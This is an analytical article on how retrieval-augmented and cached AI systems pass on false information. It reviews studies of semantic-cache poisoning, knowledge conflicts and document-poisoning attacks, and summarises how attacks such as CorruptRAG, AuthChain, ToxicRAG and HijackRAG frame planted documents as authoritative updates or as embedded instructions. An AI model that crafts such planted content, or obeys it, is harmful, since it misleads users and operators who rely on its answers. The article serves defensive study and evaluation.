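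In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a third test, on financial text, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items.

Habler and colleagues then scanned a million passages of web text from MS MARCO, a standard search collection, without planting any hubs. The score at the 99th percentile was 2.3, at the 99.9th it was 5.0, and no passage scored above 10. The planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored 13 to 17, so they recommend investigating anything that scores above 10.

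That gap is less certain than it looks, because the two sets of scores come from different stores. The scanner's standard setting runs 10,000 queries and takes the top 20 results for each, or 200,000 in total. At least 800,000 of the million passages would therefore never come up, whereas an item in a 5,000-item collection would come up 40 times on average. The paper doesn't report planting a hub among the million passages, and one planted there might have scored quite differently.

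Harmless hubs can hide harmful ones. In a further experiment, Habler and colleagues put 15 harmless hubs that matched all subjects into a store with ten malicious hubs aimed at particular subjects. The ten highest-scoring items were all harmless hubs, so reviewing them revealed none of the malicious ones. When the researchers scanned using only queries from the targeted subject, they found all ten malicious hubs.

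### Caches that return finished answers

When the shop's assistant retrieves the returns passage, the model still has a chance to reject it. An answer cache removes that chance. A semantic cache, which compares questions by their vectors, counts a new question q as matching a stored question s when their similarity reaches a threshold τ:

$$\cos(E(s), E(q)) \ge \tau$$

where E is the encoder. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba all offer semantic caches on their cloud platforms.

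Without a cache, about 3,240 of the shop's 6,000 customers hear "90 days" in a month. If a cache saves the first answer and gives it to everyone else, there is a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that all 6,000 hear it and a 46% chance that none do.

Hubs probably matter less in a cache than popular questions do. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness doesn't occur when a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance of it, and the cache's threshold sets a similar limit.

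### Right answers to the wrong question

A cache can also give an answer that was correct for one customer to another who asked a slightly different question. "How long do I have to return a coat?" and "How long do I have to return a coat bought in the sale?" are nearly identical as vectors, but the shop may have different rules for sale items. Raising the threshold prevents some of these mismatches, but the cache then answers fewer questions. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) therefore proposes judging a cache by how often its matches are right at each share of questions it could be set to answer.

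Measured rates of wrong matches vary widely. At a threshold of 0.8, *GPT Semantic Cache* found more than 97% of matches correct. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested GPTCache's matching on pairs of Quora questions and found about 10% of matches unsuitable at a threshold of 0.7, and 3% even under ideal conditions. In a *MeanCache* (2024) test with 700 unique queries, GPTCache produced 233 false matches and the paper's own system produced 89. Requests built on a common template are especially hard to match correctly. When *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tried GPTCache on them, every match was wrong.

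Zhang, Yao and colleagues got much worse results from ordinary prompts at a threshold of 0.9.

| Prompts | Number | Matches that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | 63,796 | 15.8% |
| Search queries | 60,000 | 14.2% |
| Classification tasks | 45,000 | 53.3% |

Part of the explanation may be the encoder used in the test, e5. Pathak and Sharma found that a large model of that name gave unusually similar vectors to queries on different subjects. A threshold of 0.9 may therefore be stricter with one encoder than with another. The test also counted a match as valid only if the data set put both prompts in the same group, so a stored answer that suited a prompt from another group would count as wrong. Still, an operator who copied a threshold from one system to another could end up with a cache that usually returns wrong answers.

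A safer approach is to set a limit on errors and let the cache learn how strict to be, as a system called vCache does for each stored entry. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) found that vCache made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed on three public streams of queries. If the limit were wrong answers on 2% of queries, the actual rate would be 0.24–1.1%. Cui and colleagues treat the unused allowance as wasted capacity, and their own method answers 40% more queries from the cache by pooling evidence across similar questions. The limit covers the total number of errors, so many of them could still come from one popular entry.

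### Planted answers and the checks against them

An attacker can exploit loose matching by getting a cache to save a harmful answer that other users' questions trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tested this with 50 ordinary questions, tailoring a planted entry to each one. On average, 86.9% of the questions triggered their planted entries in GPTCache, 80.6% in Amazon's service and 88.3% in Microsoft's. Because each question had its own entry, these figures don't mean that one entry captured most of the traffic. In a staged example with a financial agent, a user's question about market news triggered a planted answer that placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

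*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which a model writes the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a fresh answer, which are then compared with the start of the stored one. This reduced the share of planted entries holding the intended harmful answer that the cache returned from 80–97% to 0–14%, depending on the attack. With the main model and encoder, the cache kept 93% of its legitimate matches. But an attack that put a normal answer first and the harmful content later still succeeded in 17% of attempts.

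Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead check the stored question for text that is missing from the new question and seems to have influenced the stored answer. They compared this check with seven other defences on three attacks, adjusting each defence to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows four of the eight defences.

| Defence | Constrained answer poisoning, blocked | Semantic cache poisoning, blocked | Key collision, blocked | Added time per match |
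|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| A language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| The paper's own check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

With this check in place, the attacks' overall success rates fell from 30.0%, 80.2% and 91.6% to 0.6%, 2.6% and 1.4%. The comparison comes from the researchers who devised both the winning method and constrained answer poisoning, but their explanation for LaCache's weaker results is plausible. LaCache can miss a wrong answer worded much like the right one, as with "You have 90 days" and "You have 30 days". Liang and colleagues themselves say that subtle misinformation falls outside their guarantee.

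The new check is much less effective against accidental mismatches. On the ordinary prompts, it rejected 30.6% of all matches for chat requests, 3.5% for search queries and 7.4% for classification tasks. Excluding the valid matches it rejected, it caught roughly 35%, 3% and 9% of the invalid ones, so most wrong matches would still reach users.

Neither defence is designed to catch the shop's typo. If a customer asks about returns and the model answers "90 days" from the handbook, the cache saves a question with no suspicious text in it. If the same model answered again, it would use the same handbook and could easily begin the same way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the model answers any rewording of the question correctly.

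Giving each user a separate cache would confine both planted answers and honest mistakes to that user. Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider this defence against attackers, but point out that it lowers the share of questions the cache can answer and raises costs. Few customers ask the shop about its returns period twice, so separate caches would save the shop very little.

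## When a model believes what it retrieves

The 60% chance that the shop's assistant repeats the typo after retrieving it is invented. In tests, models given false retrieved text adopted it about 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, the error and the rest of the prompt.

The attack success rate can be low even when retrieval hardly ever fails. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured the two steps separately. For each of 100 questions with definite answers, they picked a false answer and planted text in the store that stated it. In the simplest version, the text was one plain sentence. The attack success rate, the share of questions for which the system gave the planted answer, is again r × a, where r is the share of planted texts that reached the top five results and a is the share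 of those whose answer the model repeated.

| Model | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 32.2% | 32% |
| A 7B Qwen model tuned for step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 24.2% | 24% |

The retriever offered almost no protection, so nearly all of it must have come from the model's own judgement and the other passages. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a system harder to mislead with simple falsehoods. But when the falsehood was a plain sentence, the two models differed by eight questions in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Both models were more easily misled by falsehoods written to persuade.

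The paper is unclear about how many false sentences were added for each question. Its formal definition of the attack adds one document per question, but its set-up describes generating five rounds of documents per question to increase the chance of retrieval. One false sentence per question seems more likely, because five near-identical sentences could have filled all five places in the prompt, leaving nothing there to contradict them.

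### What the model learned and what the passage says

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training, or when two retrieved passages contradict each other. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested conflicts with training using 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They first asked each model the question without the page to get its unaided answer, then changed the answer on the page and asked again with the page in the prompt.

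| Model | Repeated the wrong page when its own answer was right | Kept its own right answer | Followed the correct page when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

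In the remaining cases, the answer matched neither the page nor the model's earlier answer. These models are all long out of date, but the table shows that a more capable model is not necessarily better at resisting bad pages. GPT-4o topped a popular leaderboard at the time, yet it repeated a page's wrong answer about twice as often as Claude Opus.

The left-hand figures come from questions the model could answer by itself. No model learned this shop's returns period in training, so the shop's adoption rate is probably closer to the right-hand column, where the model had no correct answer of its own. If a were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the typo would cause 4,860 wrong answers to the main question in a month rather than 3,240.

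### What makes a model doubt a passage

The further a page's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model accepted it. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no page. It accepted a page that gave 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the page gave 300 mg. The same was true of names. It accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

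The shop's typo tripled the correct number, which is one of the changes Wu and colleagues made. A model might reject a returns period of 3,000 days, but it is less likely to reject 90, because plenty of real shops allow that long.

Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence, using the probability it gave to the words of its unaided answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the page, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance of following the page by only 45 points.

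GPT-4 also followed pages more often when told to stick absolutely to the text than when told to use reasonable judgement. An operator who writes a strict prompt to stop the assistant from inventing policies therefore makes it more likely to repeat the typo.

Two of the models were less likely to repeat a wrong page when Wu and colleagues added four other documents for each question. They chose these documents because they were similar to the question, not because they contradicted the error.

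| Model and number of documents | Repeated the wrong page | Followed the correct page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 58% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, five | 38% | 87% |
| Claude Opus, one | 29% | 90% |
| Claude Opus, five | 24% | 78% |

For GPT-4o this looks like a good bargain. Claude Opus lost more on correct pages than it gained on wrong ones.

Relevant documents can make a model less likely to reject a false premise. *IRB* (2026) tested models on questions built on a false premise, where the right response is to refuse. Models did best when they had knowledge that contradicted the premise and the retrieved documents were obviously unhelpful, because they ignored the documents. When retrieval worked properly, that knowledge helped less, and the models tended to attempt an answer.

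A passage's position in the prompt probably matters too. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* that a model reading many documents together can miss one because of where it appears. They designed their system to avoid this problem, but did not measure how a false document's position affects the chance that a model believes it.

### When the documents disagree

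Wang and colleagues built a test called RAMDocs from 500 ambiguous questions. One asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth. The correct response gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998, which comes from a false document. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or useless. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date in a real document with a plausible wrong one.

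A response scores only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. The other test, FaithEval, has 1,000 questions, each with conflicting documents but a single right answer.

| Model | RAMDocs, no documents | RAMDocs, all documents in the prompt | FaithEval, no documents | FaithEval, all documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% |
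| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 21.0% |

The low RAMDocs scores partly reflect the strict marking, since a model that mentions only the basketball player gets no credit. On FaithEval, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the documents than without them.

Scores fell sharply as the number of false documents rose. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions, each with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer, and added between one and three documents that supported a wrong answer. As the number rose, the score of a system that put every document into one prompt fell by 46%. Models also favour the better-documented answer when every document is correct. When one valid answer had three documents and the other had one, the score fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the less common answer. If an old leaflet and an old web page both repeated the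 shop's 90 days, a model might choose that figure over the one on a single correct policy page.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents that change over time, found that models rejected a false premise when they had a correct document but accepted it when they had none.

### Tests on more recent models

Models from 2025 still copy false context. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, multiple-choice questions about 2,135 listed companies. To mislead the models, they inserted the target company's name into another company's Wikipedia summary. The resulting text read naturally but gave the wrong headquarters, founding year, industry or leaders.

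False text lowered accuracy substantially, and models could do worse with it than with no text. Larger models were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. Irrelevant text did less damage than false text about the right company. Greater knowledge of a market's companies only sometimes protected a model.

Small models can do much worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested versions of Qwen, Phi and Llama. Of 2,350 answers the models gave after reading a misleading passage, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were right. With the correct passage, the same models got between 53% and 73% of these questions right. The adoption rate therefore understates the harm here, because over a third of the answers were wrong in a way the passage did not suggest.

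*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of the newest models, using worked examples instead of retrieved passages. In each of 3,500 prompts, several examples consistently apply a false rule from a field such as physics or history, and the wording hints that the rule is something like a personal theory. The model must then answer a question that calls for the real rule. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the false rule in 40% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82%, and four other recent models in 50% to 57%.

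These figures don't measure how often models adopt bad entries from a store. A row of worked examples usually leads a model to continue the pattern, which may explain some of these failures. When Li and colleagues removed the examples for a set of smaller models, the share of real-world answers rose by about 30 percentage points, compared with 8 points when they removed only the statement of the rule.

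In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), the false statement is in the user's own message. A student or professor repeats an error and asks for search terms or papers about it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, challenged the error in 65.3% of responses. They did so less often when the user said the error came from a textbook than from a friend. If retrieved text works the same way, models would also be less likely to challenge an error in a company handbook.

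In the same study, 300 people rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. Even after an explicit correction, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time. After a hedged correction, the figure was 28.7%. Many responses were long, and the correction took up only two or three lines. A customer could likewise miss the assistant's caveat about the 90 days and end up with the wrong date.

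### Scanning and typing errors

Most of these experiments use deliberate errors. Accidental damage is more complicated because it affects retrieval as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the two effects separately in OHRBench, the scanning test described earlier. They scored retrieval by how much of the relevant text it returned, and each answer by its overlap with the correct one.

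| Source of the store's text | Relevant text retrieved | Answer score with the right page supplied | Answer score for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked the text | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Best scanning tool | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |

The whole system lost five points, which is the 14% gap already mentioned. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the text at three levels of severity. Severe misreadings cut the performance of most retrievers and models by nearly half. Formatting faults, such as stray layout commands, mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts. With severe misreadings, the share of questions answered correctly despite a scanning error was 3.5 percentage points higher for a model with 72 billion weights than for one with 7 billion.

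OHRBench measures how much accuracy models lose, not how often they adopt errors from the text they retrieve. A model's score falls whether it cannot interpret a smudged table or confidently repeats a wrong number from it. The researchers also removed questions that models could answer without documents, so the models had little knowledge of their own to check a misreading against.

Evidence on individual characters is consistent with this. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) reports that accuracy on MultiOCR-QA, a multilingual test, was significantly lower when scanning had corrupted characters. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study, GARAG, which added artificial typing errors to plain text.

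Spelling mistakes, however, are a poor comparison for the shop's typo. A model that reads "retrun" can guess the intended word, or at least has a sign that something is wrong. Typing 90 for 30 leaves a normal sentence with no sign of the error. The altered figures in *ClashEval* are a closer match, although Wu and colleagues changed them deliberately.

### The deference dilemma

It would be convenient if a model could accept every correct passage and reject every wrong one. An argument against this runs as follows:

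1. Retrieval helps because the model defers to the store on matters it does not know.
2. On those matters, the model has no knowledge with which to check a passage, so it defers to false passages too.
3. A model that accepted only what it already believed would avoid those errors but gain nothing from retrieval.

If all three are true, the benefits of retrieval and the errors it passes on come from the same behaviour, so reducing one reduces the other.

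There is strong evidence that correct pages help models answer questions. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a page and 94.1% with the correct one. On questions about recent news, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. However, Havaldar and Santus found that correct summaries made models less accurate on markets they knew little about. Models apparently make better use of a passage when they already know something about its subject.

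Deference can be worth having even when many pages are wrong. Suppose a share q of the pages that GPT-4o receives are wrong, and that it keeps its own right answer 32.7% of the time when they are. Retrieval then breaks even when

$$0.941\,(1-q) + 0.467 \times 0.327\,q = 0.467$$

which gives a q of about 0.60. On these questions, some 60% of the pages would have to be wrong before GPT-4o did better without them. (The formula assumes that GPT-4o is always wrong when both the page and its own answer are.)

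A model that resists errors in retrieved pages doesn't necessarily make less use of correct ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct pages equally often, but Claude Opus repeated wrong ones about half as often as GPT-4o. A model may know enough to find a claim implausible without knowing the exact answer, or it may have another passage to compare with the claim.

A model's own knowledge is a weak check on outdated entries. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models could tell when 2,003 past facts had been true. Averaged over the facts, the five best models preferred a correct date to an incorrect one 72–83% of the time. But even the most consistent model avoided all mistakes on only 6% of facts. That standard is harsh, since each fact had dozens of wrong dates to reject, and the models date from 2024. Still, a model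 that cannot reliably tell when something was true will struggle to spot an outdated page.

The last premise is nearly true by definition. The exception is a model that gives two answers similar probability, since a passage could determine which one it outputs without adding any new information.

### Can a model learn when to defer?

A model could avoid the dilemma by learning which passages to trust. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version that needs no training. The system answers once with the page and once without it, compares each answer's confidence with that of other answers produced the same way, and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. The published error rates appear to be calculated over all cases, half with right pages and half with wrong ones, so the table doubles them to give the rate within each half.

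| GPT-4o | Repeated a wrong page when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the page was right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 4% |
| With the confidence comparison | 21% | 17% |

In the even mix, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Most stores contain a much smaller share of errors, and the method could do harm there. If 1% of pages were wrong and these rates still held, the comparison would prevent about two errors per 1,000 questions and cause about 68 new ones, because the model would reject so many correct pages. It would prevent as many errors as it caused if about 27% of the pages were wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data set contains more errors than a real system would encounter.

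Training may do better. Li and colleagues trained four models on pairs of prompts that were identical except for text indicating whether the rule in the examples applied. When the text indicated that the rule was private, hypothetical or not in use, the model had to give the real answer. The trained models improved by 9.2% on average at resisting false rules and by 5.8% on a general test of learning from valid examples. Both abilities can therefore improve together, which counts against a strict form of the dilemma. Training models only to follow examples made them up to 15 points worse at resisting false rules.

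What the models learned, though, was to notice wording that shows when a rule doesn't apply. The shop's handbook contains no such wording.

Comparing documents against each other relies less on the model's own knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate for up to three rounds, and had another copy write the final answer. On FaithEval, this raised the scores of Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini to 43.1%, 57.7% and 38.5%, gains of 16 to 19 points over a single prompt. On RAMDocs, the gains were only 2 to 6 points. The method also needs at least one document that contradicts the error.

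Prompting a model to hesitate can also work. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models challenged more false statements when their responses were made to begin with "Wait a minute", but some also challenged more true ones. An assistant that began every answer this way might question the mistyped 90 days, but it would have no better reason to doubt that figure than the correct 30. It would need a second source for the returns period, such as the terms printed on the receipt.

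## What a single false document has done in tests and in public

Most experiments so far changed a fact in a document and left the rest of its wording alone. An attacker can choose all the wording, and since 2024 researchers have been testing how much that matters. With one planted document per question, the four main attacks in this section produced the false answer for 22% to 98% of questions, depending on the attack, the model and the test.

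### Five planted texts in a store of millions

Zou and colleagues released PoisonedRAG in 2024 and published it in 2025. The attack plants several texts for each question. They tested it on three public question sets that later studies have reused. Natural Questions has real Google searches answered in Wikipedia, HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MS-MARCO has web searches answered from documents that Bing found.

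For each of 100 questions from each set, the researchers chose a false answer and planted five texts supporting it. The system retrieved five passages per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

| Question set | Passages in the store | Right before the attack | Gave the planted answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
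| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Zou and colleagues attacked ten questions at a time, so the store held only 50 planted texts, less than 0.002% of even the smallest store. But these texts filled between 89% and 100% of the five places for retrieved text in the prompt, so PaLM 2 usually had no other retrieved text to use. Even an enormous store can contain very little about a specific question, such as who wrote a particular song. When they repeated the attack on a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

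They also fixed the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, which shows how much the attack depends on outnumbering the genuine passages.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text still worked about half the time, within the range of adoption rates other researchers found for simpler errors.

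The planted texts had almost no effect on other questions. Of 1,000 untargeted questions, 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none got a different answer because of it. One question, about how many seasons *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* ran, retrieved a planted text about the number of Death Stars. Unlike hubs, each planted text matches little besides its own question.

The success rates slightly overstate the attack's success because they count any answer that contains the false one. For example, they count GPT-4's reply that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers checked answers by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by a point.

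### One document per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one document per question. It reads like an update, stating that many sources give the correct answer but are out of date.

The CorruptRAG tests used the same three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG limited to one text. Retrieval explained little of the difference. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the system retrieved PoisonedRAG's text for 99% of questions and CorruptRAG's for 98%. Dividing each attack's success rate by its retrieval rate gives how often the model adopted the false answer once the text was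 retrieved, about 70% for PoisonedRAG and 99% for CorruptRAG.

False updates are hard for a model to reject because they look like real ones, which the store is partly meant to supply.

AuthChain, the attack Chang and colleagues (2025) present in *One Shot Dominance*, relies more on apparent authority. Its document cites an institution and a recent date to support the false answer. They tested it on the full stores that come with the three question sets, using six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each rival attack also had one document per question. One of them, HijackRAG, includes an instruction to the model to give the false answer.

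| Average success over six models | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87.0% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 81.5% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 56.2% | 43.7% |

Rewording the questions changed AuthChain's success rate by no more than six percentage points for any model. Prior conversation had a larger effect. When GPT-3.5 received three rounds of related discussion before the target question, the success rate fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the earlier discussion supplied evidence for the correct answer.

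ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues released in September 2026, combines both ideas. Its documents contain a story about why the accepted answer has changed and name several institutions that supposedly agree. On four small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, it succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO.

### Every paper's own attack wins

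The three one-document papers report different success rates for the same attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest rate for each attack across the models and question sets in each paper, with one document per question.

| Attack | Tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Tests by Chang and colleagues | Tests by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% | 25–69% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG | 84–98% | not tested | 28–77% |
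| AuthChain | not tested | 74–90% | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | 61–91% |

The researchers' own attack has the highest range in every column. Each attack may improve on earlier work, but researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Lu and colleagues also used smaller models than the CorruptRAG paper did, and a different retriever, so both sets of results for CorruptRAG could be right.

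ToxicRAG's lead over its rivals is particularly uncertain. It matched or beat the best of them in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by at most 11 percentage points. But each result comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have picked different questions for different attacks. ToxicRAG's success rate with Llama 3 on Natural Questions was 88% in these tests but 71% in a separate comparison of retrievers with apparently the same settings, a difference larger than any of its leads.

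None of these papers includes tests of a leading model from 2026. The attacks worked on small models and on models from about 2022 to 2025. Newer models may be less vulnerable, but they still often followed false context in the 2026 tests described in the previous section.

### A store that was nearly half false

ToxicRAG's main tests also used far smaller stores than those in the other papers. The software indexed only the genuine passages linked to the chosen questions, then added 100 planted documents.

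| Question set | Genuine passages in the full store | Genuine passages indexed | Planted share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | 44–47% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 33% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 1.1% |

Because the system had so few genuine passages to choose from, it often retrieved documents planted for other questions. On Natural Questions, 47% of the passages it retrieved were planted, although the document planted for each question could account for only one in five.

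The attack succeeded less often on the larger MS-MARCO store, and the main reason seems to be that the retriever returned planted documents less often. A planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the MS-MARCO questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all the questions. If the model gave the false answer only when it had a planted document to read, it repeated the error in at least 92% of those cases.

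Lu and colleagues ran one test with larger stores. They built stores of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 genuine passages from HotpotQA, keeping those linked to the 100 questions and choosing the rest at random. They present the results in a chart and conclude that ToxicRAG's success varied less with store size than CorruptRAG's did. This was again a single run with one model. Even the largest store held only about 2% of the full HotpotQA collection, and most of the random passages would have had nothing to do with the questions.

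The full-store results for PoisonedRAG and AuthChain are better evidence that a store's size alone gives little protection. Whether a planted document is retrieved depends on how it ranks against the passages closest to its question, and adding a million passages on other subjects doesn't change which passages those are.

### One document, one question

In all of these papers, "one document" means one per target question, so an attack on 100 questions takes 100 documents. PoisonedRAG's standard version would take 500. The attacker also has to anticipate roughly what people will ask.

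This is much weaker than being able to corrupt a whole store with a single text, but one question can matter a great deal if enough people ask it. In the earlier example with 200 handbook passages, the ten most common questions made up half of all questions asked, so an attacker could target half of what people ask with ten documents.

Suppose somebody plants a false returns leaflet in the shop's document store, and it succeeds as often as AuthChain did on Natural Questions, about 78% of the time on average. Of the 6,000 customers who ask about returns in a month, we would expect about 4,680 to get the wrong answer, compared with 3,240 for the typo.

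That average may be misleading, though, because the 78% is a share of different questions, not of repeated attempts at the same one. Perhaps 78 questions in 100 go wrong every time and the other 22 never do. If so, there would be a 78% chance that all 6,000 customers got the false answer and a 22% chance that none did. To find out how close this is to the truth, researchers would have to ask each question many times in slightly different words and report the results for each question separately.

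### A plain mistake is much less persuasive

These success rates shouldn't be applied to the handbook's typo, because the clerk who typed 90 wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Chang and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the effect of a false fact from that of its presentation. They took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and changed the correct answer to a wrong one in genuine documents. They then made a second version of each altered document with added signs of authority. The models received one version or the other alongside documents that gave the correct answer.

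| Model | Plain error, half the documents correct | With authority, half correct | Plain error, three-quarters correct | With authority, three-quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o hardly ever repeated a plain error but repeated nearly half of those presented with apparent authority. Correct documents therefore seem to protect well against honest mistakes but poorly against deliberate falsehoods.

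The low figures offer the shop little reassurance, because GPT-3.5 could already answer these questions without the retrieved text, and the later models probably could too. The shop's assistant can't do that, and it has no second passage that contradicts the typo.

Presentation can also help accurate documents. In a related test, Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine documents so that each covered every part of the question it answered. When three-quarters of the documents were false, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2%. A company could do the same for its most important passages, perhaps by stating the returns period, the kinds of goods it covers and the policy's effective date together.

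### Correct passages can crowd out false ones

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Seven attacks are meant to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the other six are meant to make it refuse to answer. GPT-4o-mini was the standard model, and the system again retrieved five passages.

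This benchmark apparently planted five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG. Its retrieval scores reach 1.00, but a single planted text among five retrieved passages could not score above 0.33. Its results are therefore not evidence about single documents, but they help explain when planted texts fail.

PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions in the benchmark, compared with 97% in the original test. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the difference to the model. The original test used PaLM 2, which Google has withdrawn, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

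They also made two larger versions of each store by adding texts that supported the correct answers. The table uses the version of CorruptRAG that held up best.

| Question set and attack | Original store | Some correct texts added | Many added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
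| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |

Much of this protection came from the retriever. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG's texts made up about 95% of the retrieved texts in the original store, 40% after the first addition and 17% after the larger one. The correct texts replaced them, so the model received fewer false claims. In the original store, the retriever found only one correct text for most of these questions even before the attack.

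On the original Natural Questions store, most attacks remained about as effective with 30 retrieved passages as with five, because most of the extra passages were irrelevant and did not add correct information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found the same for CorruptRAG with a single document.

Even so, adding correct texts is not always enough. In the one-document tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. A document that dismisses the correct answer as out of date gives the model a reason to discount the passages that support that answer.

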